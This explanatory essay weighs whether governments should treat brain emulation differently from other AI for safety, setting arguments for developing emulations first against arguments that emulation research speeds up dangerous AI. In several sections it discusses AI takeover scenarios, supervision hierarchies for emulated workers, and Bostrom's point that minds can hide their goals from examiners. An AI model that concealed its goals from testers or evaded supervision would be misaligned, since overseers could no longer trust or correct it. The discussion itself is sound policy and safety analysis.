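# Should governments treat brain emulation differently from other AI for safety?

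## What a brain emulation is and what governments could do about it

A brain emulation is a computer program that reproduces the causal workings of a particular person's brain closely enough to behave as that person would. It is also called a whole brain emulation, an upload or an em. Today's AI systems are de novo AI, meaning AI that does not copy a brain. Developers train them on data. Nobody has yet emulated a human or a mouse.

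Emulation comes up in debates about AI safety because it might reduce some risks and increase others. A program that copies a person's brain may also have that person's values. If this claim, called value inheritance, is true, emulation offers a more direct route to human values than training does. But the copy might abuse the powers that come with being software, and AI developers might get new algorithms from the research needed to build it long before anyone copies a person. The policy question is whether any of this justifies treating emulation differently from other AI, or whether governments should ignore where a system came from and look only at what it can do.

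### Scan, model, run

The idea of brain emulation began in science fiction and a few scattered studies. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) gave it the form researchers still use, which is to scan one brain in fine detail, turn the scan into a software model, and run the model on a powerful enough computer. This roadmap grew out of a two-day workshop at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute in May 2007, where participants worked on feasibility and deliberately left ethics and social effects for later.

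The first step in emulating a brain is to scan it. The parts that matter most are neurons, the cells that carry the brain's electrical signals, and synapses, the junctions through which one neuron affects another. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons. A connectome is a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses between them. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers make one. They chemically fix a dead brain, cut it into slices often only tens of nanometres thick, image each slice with an electron microscope, and use software to trace every neuron from slice to slice. The process destroys the brain, and the images show the shape of a synapse but little of the chemistry that helps to set its strength.

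A connectome alone does not determine what the neurons do, so the next step is to model how the parts work. Modellers represent each neuron with equations that have adjustable numbers, such as how fast the neuron recovers after firing. They tune these numbers to fit recordings from living brains when they have them. Otherwise, they must infer function from structure, which Zanichelli and colleagues consider an unsolved problem.

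The model also needs update rules, which describe how neurons and synapses change as a brain learns and remembers. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* (2026), a memo on emulation as a tool for AI safety, sorts the brain's processes by how long they take. A neuron's immediate response to its inputs takes milliseconds, and its physics is well established. Lasting changes in the strength of synapses take minutes to hours, and the growth and pruning of synapses takes days to weeks. The slower the process, the less researchers know about it. Most models so far leave out learning and hold the synapses fixed. Such an emulation might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes, but it could not form a memory.

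The computer then runs the model, calculating in tiny time steps how each neuron responds to the others. A brain needs something to perceive and something to move, so the emulation also needs a simulated or robotic body and surroundings. Schons (2026), in *Building Brains on a Computer*, estimates that a human-scale model would probably need all the computing power of a large data centre.

A running program's entire state is stored as numbers in memory, so whoever controls the machine can copy the program, pause it, or restore it to an earlier saved state. Its speed depends on how quickly the hardware computes each step, not on the chemistry of living cells.

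Much of the plan's appeal rests on Sandberg and Bostrom's hypothesis that builders need to know the brain's components and how they interact, but not why the whole arrangement produces intelligence. They add that builders will need some understanding in practice, if only to know which data to collect. The hypothesis also raises a safety concern, because a team could fully succeed in running a mind on its computers without being able to explain how it reaches its decisions. This is also a standard complaint about trained AI.

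### What separates an emulation from an imitation

A program can match a person's behaviour without working as the person's brain does. Sandberg and Bostrom call this simulation and distinguish it from emulation. In their definitions, a brain has state x(t) at time t, which changes under inputs I by a rule f, so that x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), and its outputs are O(t) = g(x(t)). Another system, with its own state X, rule F and output function G, simulates the brain if it gives nearly the same outputs whenever it starts from nearly the same state and receives the same inputs. It emulates the brain if, in addition, F = f, apart from a one-to-one relabelling of the states. An emulation's outputs therefore match the brain's because its inner workings match, rather than because someone chose G to produce the match.

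Zanichelli and colleagues keep this distinction and illustrate it with a language model (a program that learns to produce text from examples) trained on somebody's diary. The model may imitate the writer's style and opinions very well, but if it is asked about a childhood event that the diary omits, it will most likely make up an answer. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it had none.

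No brain model could satisfy the strict definition for long. Even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so tiny initial differences between a brain and its model would grow until the two behaved differently. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a looser standard, under which the model's errors need only be smaller than the brain's own noise, so that the emulation does things the original might have done. This makes it harder to test fidelity, meaning how closely an emulation matches the original person's behaviour over a stated period. Testers cannot just check whether the two make the same choices, because even an excellent copy would sometimes choose differently. The roadmap proposes a cleaner test for animals, which is to train the animal before the scan and see whether the emulation has kept the training.

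*State of Brain Emulation 2025*, by Zanichelli and colleagues, defines a "minimal brain emulation" and treats faithfulness as something to measure separately. According to the project's website, a minimal emulation needs roughly all the neurons, an accurate connectome, a variety of cell types, at least a simple model of each neuron, and a time step short enough to capture individual signals. It does not need to be able to learn, so a statute that used this definition would cover a program that could not remember what happened a minute ago. The meaning of "whole brain" is also unsettled. The full text sets the threshold at 90% of the neurons, while the website sets it at 95% of the neurons across 95% of the brain's volume.

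A model of a human brain need not be a model of a particular person. Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish an emulation that shows the full range of behaviour typical of the species from one that keeps most of an individual's memories and skills. Schons expects the first human models to be generic, because their builders will have to pool data from many brains. Value inheritance has little to offer for generic models, since they have no original person whose values they could keep.

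### Emulation and its neighbours

Several other kinds of system are based partly on the brain, and headline writers often confuse them with emulations. The systems differ in where their abilities and values come from.

| System | Source of its abilities | Source of its values |
|---|---|---|
| Brain emulation | One person's neurons, synapses and update rules | The same brain, if value inheritance holds |
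| Trained model | Patterns in data, much of it human writing, plus further training | The same data and the developers' choices in training |
| Brain-like AI | Learning principles borrowed from the brain, plus the system's own experience | A reward function that programmers write |
| Partial emulation | The part or aspect of the brain that it reproduces | Usually none of its own; otherwise the larger system that contains it |
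| "Digital twin" fitted to recordings | Patterns in measurements of brain activity | Whatever preferences show up in the recordings |

Trained language models are the furthest from emulation, although people find them the most humanlike. Schons compares them to aeroplanes, which fly without feathers or flapping wings. Steven Byrnes (2026) writes in *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* that language models get their abilities overwhelmingly from imitating human output.

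Brain-like AI, also called neuromorphic AI, is also de novo AI, but it borrows principles or algorithms from the brain. Byrnes argues that the human cortex learns nearly everything from scratch, guided by a reward function, a built-in scoring of events as good or bad, that sits mainly in the hypothalamus and brainstem. Many evolutionary psychologists would dispute the claim about the cortex. If Byrnes is right, a programmer who rebuilt the learning machinery would still have to supply a reward function and could choose any one, and nobody yet knows which would make the system care whether people live or die. An accurate emulation already has a reward function, because it copies the person's evolved drives along with everything the person learned under them. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, a 2014 summary of part of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, also contrasts very close copying,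 which yields an emulation, with copying a few key insights, which may yield something quite unlike a human.

A partial emulation is a model of some part or aspect of a brain, but not of a whole person. A working copy of a retina would count. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net-harmful* extends the term to an accurate long-term model of one neuron, on the grounds that even this could capture something that makes brains powerful. Partial emulations also overlap with trained models, because engineers who cannot measure some part of a brain can train a substitute for it. Each substitute reduces how much of the result is copied from the person.

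"Digital twin" is the least reliable label. In November 2026, Stanford University announced a project to build a digital twin of the human brain. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports that the team plans to train an AI model on about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people. IFLScience's *How Close Are Scientists To Creating "Digital Twins" Of Human Brains?* (2026), published two months earlier, uses the phrase for a re-creation of a single brain that can still learn and respond as the original does, rather than for a model trained on brain data.

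Size is also a poor guide to whether a model is a brain emulation. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China ran a model with 86 billion neurons, about as many as a human brain has, and based its wiring on an MRI scan of one researcher's brain. But MRI cannot resolve single cells, so they had to guess which neurons connect to which, as Schons explains. The model was therefore not an emulation of that researcher's brain.

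### Three questions that people run together

People who ask whether emulation is safe may be asking whether an accurate copy, once running, or the people who control it would endanger everyone else. The answer depends on the values of the person copied, whether those values last, and what a mind can do once it runs as software.

They may instead be asking about the research, which could do harm even if no emulation ever runs. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net-harmful* treats a finished human emulation as risky but probably well worth having. It still opposes research towards one, because partial results would reach AI developers before an emulation was finished.

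What people owe the emulation is a separate question. In *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) warn against both building AI systems that threaten humanity and mistreating systems that merit moral consideration. They imagine a company, OpenMind, that is about to emulate its first human, "Emma the Emulation". The engineers expect to adjust the connectome by trial and error and, to comply with AI safety rules, to run extensive tests in a high-security laboratory. This plan would be prudent for an ordinary program, but if Emma is a person, it looks a lot like imprisonment and experimental brain surgery.

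Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. A dangerous emulation might still deserve decent treatment, and research that should never have started might produce a harmless emulation.

### Four policies

Governments have four broad options.

- Ban emulation. The law would forbid anyone to create or run an emulation of a human, and a wider ban would also reach some of the research.
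- Develop emulation first. Governments would fund it heavily and try to have emulations working before de novo AI becomes very powerful. Unless emulation advances remarkably fast, this also means holding other AI back.
- Regulate emulation separately. A law written for emulations could cover consent to scanning, tests of fidelity, limits on copying, and protection for the emulation itself.
- Apply the same rules as to other AI. Regulators would look at what a system can do and what harm it could cause, whether its makers trained it or copied it from somebody's brain.

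The field is small enough that any of these could make a difference early. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation. Policy has had even less attention. In its career advice page *Whole brain emulation*, 80,000 Hours treats it as an open question whether anyone should work on emulation at all, and it knew of nobody studying that question full time.

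A government could use these options in sequence, for example by banning emulation for a decade and then licensing it under a special law. The scope of each option matters as much as the choice between them. A ban on running human emulations would still allow researchers to map connectomes and study update rules, so it would do almost nothing to address worries about the research. A ban on the research would cover a good deal of ordinary neuroscience unless its drafters could distinguish the two. Any law that singles out emulation also needs a definition that covers a copied person but excludes Stanford's digital twin, and it must specify how to treat a generic human model or a frozen one. Common rules for all AI would avoid most of that drafting, but they would put Emma through the same tests as a chatbot.

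## The case for developing emulations before advanced AI

Developing emulation first had supporters well before today's AI systems existed. Anna Salamon's *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?* reports an informal poll of workshop participants at the 2009 Singularity Summit, a conference on advanced AI. The vast majority thought emulation would be a safer route to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most kinds of thinking. Salamon and others who make this case expect somebody to build powerful de novo AI eventually, and they want emulated people to be there to help.

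### A familiar kind of mind

Salamon set out the argument in a 2011 conference talk, *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, which was joint work with Carl Shulman. According to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2014), both were on its staff at the time, when it was called the Singularity Institute.

Salamon argues in the talk that the present state of the world cannot last. It could give way to totalitarianism, human extinction, or an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself with or without human control. A world with emulations would not last either, because if human researchers can design AGI, emulated researchers can design it faster. Salamon concludes that passing through a period of emulation would probably make a good outcome more likely.

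One reason to develop emulations first is that developers could do more of the safety work in advance, since people already know a good deal about people. Salamon's 2009 poll report gives two examples: choosing whom to copy, and designing institutions that reward the copies for behaving well. With an unfamiliar kind of AI, much of the safety work cannot start until the system exists, and developers who are racing each other have an incentive to drop any of it that slows them down.

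Supporters also hope that emulation would give developers less room to cut corners on safety. A company can skip safety work on de novo AI and still have a very capable product. An emulation that works at all would probably have motives fairly close to the original person's, because the same copying produces both the abilities and the motives. This depends on emulations inheriting the person's values, and a rushed team might still produce something like a brain-damaged person.

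### Turning a lead into centuries

Salamon's best-known point concerns time. Suppose one country is ahead of its rivals and gets emulations first. If its computers can run them faster than biological brains, its researchers gain extra working time before anyone catches up:

subjective lead = calendar lead × speed-up

Salamon bases the lead's length in calendar time on the atomic bomb, which the United States had four years before any other country. In four years, emulations running at 1,000 times human speed would have 4,000 subjective years to design careful safety measures, and at 100 times human speed they would have 400. Nick Bostrom gives a more extreme example in *Superintelligence*, in which a six-month lead at 100,000 times human speed would give patient, cooperative emulations 50,000 years to work on controlling AI. Running more copies would add workers but would not lengthen the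 period.

The arithmetic is right, but the speed-up is a benefit only if three other things are true. The leader must have enough hardware to run emulations at these speeds. It must also not use them to build AI quickly, since the speed-up helps that work too. And the safety problem must be one that people can solve mostly by thinking.

Computers would not speed up along with the researchers. To someone living at 1,000 times normal speed, a calculation that takes a day would seem to take almost three years. Salamon counts this as an advantage. For biological people, each new generation of computers makes dangerous AI easier to build, whereas emulations would speed up with the hardware and so would not experience computers as getting faster. They would also have far more thinking time for each unit of computing power, which would favour theory over brute force. But a safety team that had to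 train and test AI systems would still get only four years' worth of computing, so the figure of 4,000 years applies best to work that needs little computing.

### Testing copies and giving them roles

Supervisors could test an emulation, restart it from a saved state and test it again. Salamon suggests they could then place copies in carefully defined roles to build an organisation more predictable than its individual members. The talk's example is the panopticon, a prison design in which guards can watch every inmate, though Salamon concedes that moral objections might rule it out.

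Bostrom describes such an organisation in more detail. In his example, its managers want to make their emulations smarter but fear the changes will corrupt them. They apply each enhancement to a small group first, and unmodified colleagues study the results before anyone else receives it. To keep watch afterwards, the organisation has one supervisor for every two workers, one higher supervisor for every two supervisors, and so on. The number of supervisors is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ... times the number of workers. This never exceeds the number of workers, so complete supervision would at most double the computing power needed.

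Bostrom sees two weaknesses in the testing. The managers need tests that work on smarter minds, but they can check those tests only on minds of existing ability. Human-level minds can also hide their goals from an examiner. He says the arrangement sounds like a North Korean labour camp, and he would soften it by using volunteers who could withdraw at any time.

Emulation gives testers a subject whose psychology they already know. Copying and restarting do little to separate it from other AI, since developers can do both with a trained model. In *Could we use untrustworthy human brain emulations to make trustworthy ones?*, Shulman (2012) describes testers who would hope to find minds that are stable, humane, and loyal to the existing order or the human population.

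### Eth's J-curve

In *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Daniel Eth gives the fullest published argument for developing emulations first. Eth compares AI built from the ground up, brain-like AI and emulation, and sketches a graph of expected safety against similarity to the human brain.

Two effects make the curve of safety against resemblance to a human brain J-shaped. As a design becomes more brain-like, it gets messier and engineers find it harder to give it whatever values they choose, so safety falls. When the design is very close to an exact copy, it begins to have human values of its own, so safety rises steeply. AI built from the ground up is on the short left arm of the J, brain-like AI is near the bottom, and an accurate emulation is at the top of the right arm. A model of a generic human brain would fall somewhere between the bottom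 and the top.

Eth's graph has no units or data, but the dip is plausible if both effects are real. Eth gives several reasons for the claim that matters for policy, which is that the right arm is higher than the left.

- Psychologists and psychiatrists already know how to look for antisocial tendencies in people, so they could screen emulations. Nobody has a comparable discipline for AI built from the ground up.
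- Small errors may be tolerable, because brains keep working despite small disturbances.
- Takeover would be slower. The world already has billions of human-level minds and none has seized control of it, whereas the first de novo AGI might be far more capable than any human. The brain's messy structure would also make an emulation hard to improve quickly, which would give people time to stop a dangerous one.
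- Emulations could build later AI more safely. People could copy researchers who are unusually intelligent and ethical, and their speed would let them supply much more of the human feedback from which AI systems can learn values.

These reasons partly conflict. Eth argues that one more human-level mind could not take over, since billions already exist. But none of those billions can copy themselves or think 1,000 times faster, and Eth relies on such speeds to explain how emulations would help. Both claims could be true if emulations were slow at first and fast later, but then the safety of the slow ones would give no assurance about the later period, when emulations would be most useful.

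Eth admits that market pressure could outweigh any preference for copying ethical people and could lead firms to treat safeguards as a luxury. Eth draws on *The Age of Em*, a book by the economist Robin Hanson about an economy run by emulations. Hanson expects typical emulations to be smarter, more patient and less prone to mistakes than people are today, and perhaps more law-abiding and better at coordinating, all of which would help with safety. But he also expects employers to choose whom to copy by how profitable they are, and competition to be fiercer than it is now.

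The J-curve also implies that a programme that stops halfway could leave the world worse off. Bostrom wrote in The Conversation's *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen* (2014) that a cruder process yielding "a distorted human-ish mind" would probably come before faithful emulation. Brain-like AI might come even sooner.

Eth therefore wants governments to speed up only some of the technologies that emulation needs, particularly nanoscale neural probes. These tiny devices could record activity inside a living brain in finer detail than a single cell. Eth doubts that anyone could build an emulation without them, because slicing up a dead brain reveals its structure but not its activity. Engineers might not need such detail for brain-like AI, which they could build from general principles. Probes would also help brain-like AI overtake AI built from the ground up. But Eth expects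 brain-like AI and emulation to arrive close together, so speeding up probes by a few years would be more likely to change which of those two came first.

### Bostrom's doubts about the benefits

Bostrom is more sceptical. In chapter 14 of *Superintelligence*, he considers three supposed advantages of emulation and finds a problem with each. *Superintelligence 27* summarises the chapter for a reading group.

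People might understand an emulation's performance better than an AI's, because they have long experience of what human minds can and cannot do. Bostrom finds this plausible for an unmodified copy. It is much less clear that anyone could predict how the copy would respond to changes meant to make it smarter. Careful programmers might also design an AI from the start so that people could understand it and how it would change.

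An emulation might inherit human motives, but Bostrom argues that capturing them could require very high fidelity, possibly higher than an emulation needs to do useful work. Even a perfect copy could be selfish or cruel, as humans can. Nobody knows how a virtuous person would behave after becoming superhumanly intelligent in an alien environment with a chance to rule the world.

Emulation might also bring a slower take-off, meaning a slower rise from human-level machine intelligence to far beyond it. Bostrom is not sure why it would, but one possible reason is that emulations use computing power inefficiently, so the first ones would have less spare hardware to expand into. Another is that they might surpass people only in speed and numbers. A slower take-off would give people more time to keep control, but it would also make it more likely that many powers would compete, which Bostrom doubts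 is desirable.

*Superintelligence 27* adds that the change could even be faster with emulation, because progress might be abrupt for an unusual reason. Hanson (2011), in *Hurry Or Delay Ems?*, argues that the speed of the transition depends on which technology matures last. If it is computing power, emulations start out slow and expensive and improve gradually. If it is the modelling of brain cells, cheap computers will already exist, and the first success could lead to huge numbers of emulations almost at once. Hanson therefore most wants to hurry cell modelling and weakly prefers to delay the hardware. A government that wanted a gentle transition would have to influence which technology matures last, and simply spending more on emulation would not do that.

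Bostrom concedes that emulation would also give more advance warning. A new idea could produce de novo AI unexpectedly, but emulation needs scanning facilities, image-processing software and years of detailed modelling. 80,000 Hours adds that scientists would very likely emulate a simple animal such as a roundworm before a human, which would give society some time to prepare.

### One dangerous transition or two

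Even if emulations were safer than de novo AI, developing them first might not make the world safer. Bostrom's argument runs as follows.

1. Mature de novo AI would be more powerful than emulation, because it does not have to keep the brain's architecture.
2. People, or emulations, would therefore still have a reason to build it after emulation arrived.
3. If emulation comes first, the world faces a dangerous transition to emulation and then a second transition to de novo AI.
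4. If de novo AI comes first and goes well, there may be no second danger, because mature AI would make emulation obsolete for everything except preserving individual minds.

Let *a* be the risk of catastrophe if de novo AI comes first, *e* the risk in the transition to emulation, and *b* the risk in the later AI transition, given that the world survived the emulation transition. The total risk with emulation first is *e* + (1 − *e*)*b*. Emulation first is safer only if this is less than *a*, so *b* must be below (*a* − *e*)/(1 − *e*).

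The figures below are illustrations, not estimates. They show how much emulations would have to reduce the later risk if the transition to emulation carried a 10% risk.

| Risk if de novo AI comes first (*a*) | Later AI risk must be below (*b*) | Reduction that emulations must achieve |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 55.6% | 7% |
| 30% | 22.2% | 26% |
| 12% | 2.2% | 81% |

Bostrom says that developing emulations first should appeal only to people who are quite pessimistic about biological humans managing the arrival of AI, because an optimist would need emulations to remove nearly all the risk from AI to justify the extra transition, while a pessimist would need them to remove only a little. He thinks emulations would probably make the later transition to AI safer, since they would narrow the gap between AI and its overseers and could use a lead in the way Salamon describes. But he doubts that this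 gain would outweigh the added risk of the extra transition.

Eth accepts that de novo AI would be more powerful than emulations and that a second transition would probably follow. But Eth thinks *e*, the risk from emulations, is small because early emulations would be roughly as safe as people, and that most of the danger lies in building de novo AI, which emulations would help with. Eth adds that if a team of highly competent emulations could not build safe AI, biological humans would be even less likely to manage it. Even *A case that whole brain emulation research is net-harmful* grants that a true human emulation might make itself more intelligent and then somehow stop AI from killing everyone.

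Being better at building safe AI is not enough if emulations also make it easier for someone else to build unsafe AI. Eth has to assume that the careful emulations stay ahead of the rest or can coordinate with them. Hanson doubts that emulations would speed up AI research more than other research. In *Researcher Returns Diminish*, he compares learning from a brain's circuits to learning to program by reading other people's tangled code. He also expects emulations to experience a career of a century or more in the time the economy takes to double. If de novo AI took ten doublings to arrive, emulations would have at least a thousand subjective years to prepare.

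Bostrom's objection assumes that the transition to emulation is a serious danger in itself, and that a world which got through the arrival of de novo AI would not face another danger of the same size. The objection is much weaker if emulations are about as dangerous as an influx of talented immigrants, and very strong if a small group could use them to seize power.

### A society with emulations in it

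Salamon and Eth mostly imagine a capable research team, but other supporters argue that emulations would make AI safer simply by being common. Developers could have a human mind check far more of an AI system's decisions, because emulated reviewers would be faster and cheaper than biological ones. AI would have a smaller advantage over the people around it. Businesses might also invest less in AI, because emulations could do many of the same jobs. And a society that had to deal with digital criminals, or with the theft and enslavement of emulated people, would probably get used to policing large computers.

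The argument about investment is the weakest of these. An economy full of emulations would grow faster and build many more computers, so AI could arrive sooner even if it received a smaller share of investment. Businesses would still want AI workers that don't need rest or have a moral claim to it.

Experts did not agree that emulation would help when they discussed the question at a March 2019 workshop organised by the Carboncopies Foundation, an emulation research group (Keith Wiley, 2019, *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety*). The foundation's founder, Randal Koene, asked whether emulation would let humanity keep up with AI or would make the danger worse, for example by giving enormous power to one malicious person.

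Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and of two organisations concerned with catastrophic risk, doubted that emulation could help people keep up, saying that little could have kept horses competitive with cars. He also worried that emulations might gain an advantage by giving up part of their humanity. Anders Sandberg, co-author of the 2008 roadmap, wanted the dangers of AI to become apparent early, while people could still manage them, and thought that emulation research would not necessarily speed up AI much. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel considered emulation a terrible way to develop self-improving AI and preferred to engineer such systems directly.

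Tallinn's horse analogy is a good reply to anyone who hopes that emulations will compete with AI forever, but a weaker one to Salamon, whose argument only requires emulations to arrive before advanced AI and use the time well. Goertzel's complaint that emulations are hard to improve almost supports Eth, who considers that difficulty a safety feature.

### What today's AI changes

Salamon, Bostrom and Eth made these arguments before large language models existed, and several of their premises now look different.

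Eth called it a Herculean task to specify values such as fairness or happiness in a way that an AI would understand. Eth also discussed AI that learns values from people, but warned that people could supply only so much data and feedback in a given time. Language models have since learned what people mean by such words from the huge amount of existing human writing. The harder problem now is making sure a system acts on human values when it has the chance to do otherwise. Emulation might still help with that, but emulations are no longer the only kind of AI that starts with a detailed grasp of human values.

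Bostrom hoped that programmers might design AI to be understandable, but developers train today's models instead of designing them that way. This weakens one of his objections to emulation, although emulations could be just as opaque.

The contrast between gradual emulation and sudden AI has also weakened. Eth feared that the first de novo AGI might arrive far ahead of human ability and quickly take over. Instead, developers have released a series of models, each somewhat more capable than the last, and have had years to study the weaker ones. A sudden jump could still come later, but trained models are better understood than they were in 2011, and people can also use them as fast, copyable researchers. Salamon's point about multiplying researchers therefore applies to any AI that can do safety research, provided its users can trust the results.

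The largest change is that capable AI has arrived before emulation. Bostrom thought that promoting emulation made most sense if emulation and AI would otherwise arrive at about the same time. Language models now discover new theorems and find unknown security flaws, while nobody has emulated a mouse brain. Emulation could at best come before superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, and the transitions to emulation and to AI would then overlap.

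Even people who would like emulation to come first now think this depends largely on a pause in AI development. *Scanless Whole Brain Emulation*, a proposal to simulate how a brain develops instead of scanning one, says the plan would work only if efforts to build superintelligence stopped for a long time, or if AGI could build an emulation during a short pause. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* finds that most of the value of early investment comes from a scenario where a global moratorium on AI gives emulation time to mature and emulations then greatly reduce the risk, though it considers both unlikely.

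## The case against research that leads towards emulation

Some people who would welcome a working emulation still oppose trying to build one, because they expect the research to teach AI developers how the brain thinks long before anyone can emulate a person. If they are right, a government that funded emulation for safety would mostly be helping to build dangerous AI sooner.

### Bostrom's coupling argument

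Nick Bostrom made an early version of this argument in *Superintelligence*. As *Superintelligence 27* summarises it, people who try to build an emulation may get brain-like AI instead, which Bostrom thinks is probably bad. To emulate a brain, researchers must learn how neurons compute and how synapses change. Engineers can then use whatever they find useful from this knowledge in their own AI programs, without scanning anybody. The result could be the kind of AI near the bottom of Eth's J-curve.

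Coupling matters for policy because a government cannot choose to have emulation first. It can only fund research that might lead to emulation, and the same research might lead to brain-like AI. Someone could therefore believe that emulations are much safer than other AI and still oppose funding the research. Bostrom's list of reasons to promote emulation includes being relatively unworried about brain-like AI.

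The argument depends on brain-like AI being easier to finish than an emulation. In *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective*, Byrnes (2023) explains why it probably is. Anyone trying to emulate a brain would come to understand its learning algorithms well enough to build AI from them, and somebody would presumably do so before the emulation was ready. Even a team with a complete human connectome might need years more to finish the emulation. They couldn't replace a part they didn't understand with an artificial one, as builders of brain-like AI can, so they would have to find out how the real part works. They may also have to convert one person's memories into a format that suits computer chips, perhaps losing some of them.

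### Why partial emulations would come first

The 2026 essay *A case that whole brain emulation research is net-harmful* develops the worry in the most detail. Its author, who says they have no expertise in neuroscience, argues in four steps.

1. A program that behaves as a person over long periods needs many separate scientific advances.
2. Those advances will come at different times, so researchers will be able to emulate parts of the brain well before they can emulate a whole one.
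3. AI developers will take up the partial results and use them to make AI more capable.
4. The emulation project itself will probably stall before it produces a person.

Most of the essay is about the first two steps. Some brain regions are easier to reach than others, and some types of cell are rare. Scanning methods that cover more of the brain tend to show less detail. Slow changes in a neuron's gene activity are much harder to observe than its electrical signals. More money would speed up the work, but it would not let researchers skip the intermediate stages. A project could avoid partial results only by learning nothing usable about the brain for years and then learning everything at once, which the author considers conceivable but very unlikely.

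One commenter thought that a sensible project would reduce the danger by starting with flies, then mice, then small primates. The author replied that each of these would be a partial emulation too. While the careful team moved on to larger animals, somebody else could take the mouse model, enlarge its cortex many times over, and train the result as an AI system. (The cortex is the brain's outer layer, which does much of the work of perception and thought.)

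The evidence for the third step is mainly the history of AI safety research. In the author's view, safety researchers who openly studied how intelligent systems work sped up AI without learning how to make it safe. AI companies have the staff and equipment to turn an idea into a product, so they can often make more use of a discovery than the people who made it. The essay provides little documentation of this history, although Byrnes agrees that many researchers have accepted slightly faster AI progress in exchange for safety and that the results have been bad.

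The fourth step depends on the fact that a model could be good at solving problems and still lack whatever makes a person care about others. Engineers who fill gaps in a brain model with machine learning would widen this difference between ability and humaneness, because it is easier to train a part to be useful than to make it work like the human part. A stalled project is therefore likely to leave behind a capable system that is not much like a person.

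### A curve with a long bad stretch

The author summarises the argument as a curve of value against progress. Solving nearly all the problems of emulation would be very good, but solving between 5% and 95% of them would be quite bad, and most projects that made real progress would end up in that range. The percentages are rough, and the essay gives no way to measure how far along the field is. The author suggests that ordinary neuroscience is fairly unlikely to produce dangerous partial emulations soon, so the objection is mainly to projects that aim at emulation.

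A simple calculation shows what the argument requires. Let *q* be the chance that a project gets far enough to help AI developers, and *p* the chance that it finishes. Let *H* be the harm from the partial results and *V* the benefit of a finished emulation. The project is worth doing only if

*pV* > *qH*, or equivalently *p*/*q* > *H*/*V*

The ratio *p*/*q* is the chance that a project which makes serious progress goes on to finish. If an emulation would do five times as much good as the partial results do harm, that chance must be above 20% for the research to be worthwhile. The author thinks the real figure is low. The partial results would lower it further by speeding up AI progress, which leaves less time to finish an emulation before advanced AI arrives.

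The essay allows for exceptions. If another group had already worked out the brain's most powerful algorithms but not yet used them to build dangerous AI, an emulation project would reveal little more, and racing to finish it might make sense. The argument would also fail if building an emulation proved fairly easy, or if partial emulations were much less useful to AI developers than the author expects.

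The commenter who suggested starting with flies also thought that AI policy made the worry mostly irrelevant, because AI companies could not use the partial results if governments banned AI research, and would build superintelligence anyway if they didn't. The author replied that a ban would be hard to enforce on theory and small experiments, and that emulation research would keep supplying both with new ideas. Without a ban, anyone who hopes that emulated people will outdo AI must think that brains can do something AI cannot. But somebody will have put that ability into a computer before the emulation is finished, and AI developers can access it there.

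This is a good answer to people who want emulations because they might be cleverer than AI. It has less force against Salamon, who wants emulated researchers for their familiar motives and their speed. Progress in AI also weakens the argument, because there is less to gain from copying the brain as trained models become more capable.

### Secret projects and blind copying

A single well-funded project could try to do all the research in secret until it had an emulation. This would probably not work, because the project would be enormous and run for many years. People would leave and take their knowledge of methods and tools with them. Even just learning that something is possible can be enough to start others working on it.

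A project might instead try to copy the brain without understanding it, but no machine exists that can record every atom in a brain for a computer to simulate. With such a machine, nobody would in principle need to learn any algorithms, and if the simulation failed, the team could disband and share nothing. Every practical plan, however, saves effort by working out which details matter. A model of one neuron that engineers could reuse billions of times would make emulation far easier, but AI developers would want it too. Any team that had learned to copy a whole brain would also know how to copy a piece of cortex.

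Byrnes is also sceptical of blind copying, as he explains in his post *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering*. In the discussion of the 2026 essay, he compared this approach to simulating a computer chip one transistor at a time, and said that even the fastest modern computer could not run the 1972 video game Pong in real time that way. Engineers have to understand a chip's logic to reproduce its behaviour efficiently, and he expects the same to be true of the brain.

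An emulation needs the brain's update rules to be worth having, and discovering those rules is risky because it could give AI developers the brain's learning algorithms. The author agrees that copying only the brain's fast electrical signals would keep the algorithms from developers. But the resulting model could not learn, so it would be like a person for perhaps 30 seconds and about as useful as existing language models.

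### Byrnes on mapping the brain's drives

Byrnes mostly agrees with the essay. If someone told him only that they planned to work on emulation, he would guess that the work would do more harm than good. But he wants to know exactly what a project would reveal, and he is enthusiastic about connectomics, the science of mapping how neurons connect.

Byrnes bases his case on the view that the cortex learns, while the hypothalamus and brainstem supply innate drives, including the ones that make people care about each other. He wants scientists to understand the drives first and the learning algorithms much later, because otherwise engineers would have powerful learning systems without knowing how to make them compassionate.

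*Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective* argues that better brain maps would help researchers understand the drives much more than the cortex. A connectome records the connections a brain has after a lifetime of learning. These are like the trained parameters of a machine learning model, and they give only indirect evidence of the algorithm that set them. Scientists have already published a huge amount about the cortex, including a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex that contains more than 500 million synapses. Byrnes doubts that mapping the rest would reveal much more about how the cortex learns.

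The hypothalamus and brainstem pose a different problem because they consist of many specialised circuits that scientists have to study one by one. Researchers know the hunger circuits fairly well because of their connection with obesity, but have neglected many others. In the discussion of the essay, Byrnes estimated that there are a few thousand relevant groups of neurons and that scientists carefully characterise about ten a year, a rate at which the job would take centuries. A map would show researchers which groups to study first, though not what each group does.

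Byrnes also thinks that understanding the drives would do little to speed up AI. Engineers can build a powerful learning system without knowing how to give it good goals, and he says most of them ignore the question. Researchers may therefore never understand the drives unless they set out to study them, but they will eventually discover whatever is needed to make AI work.

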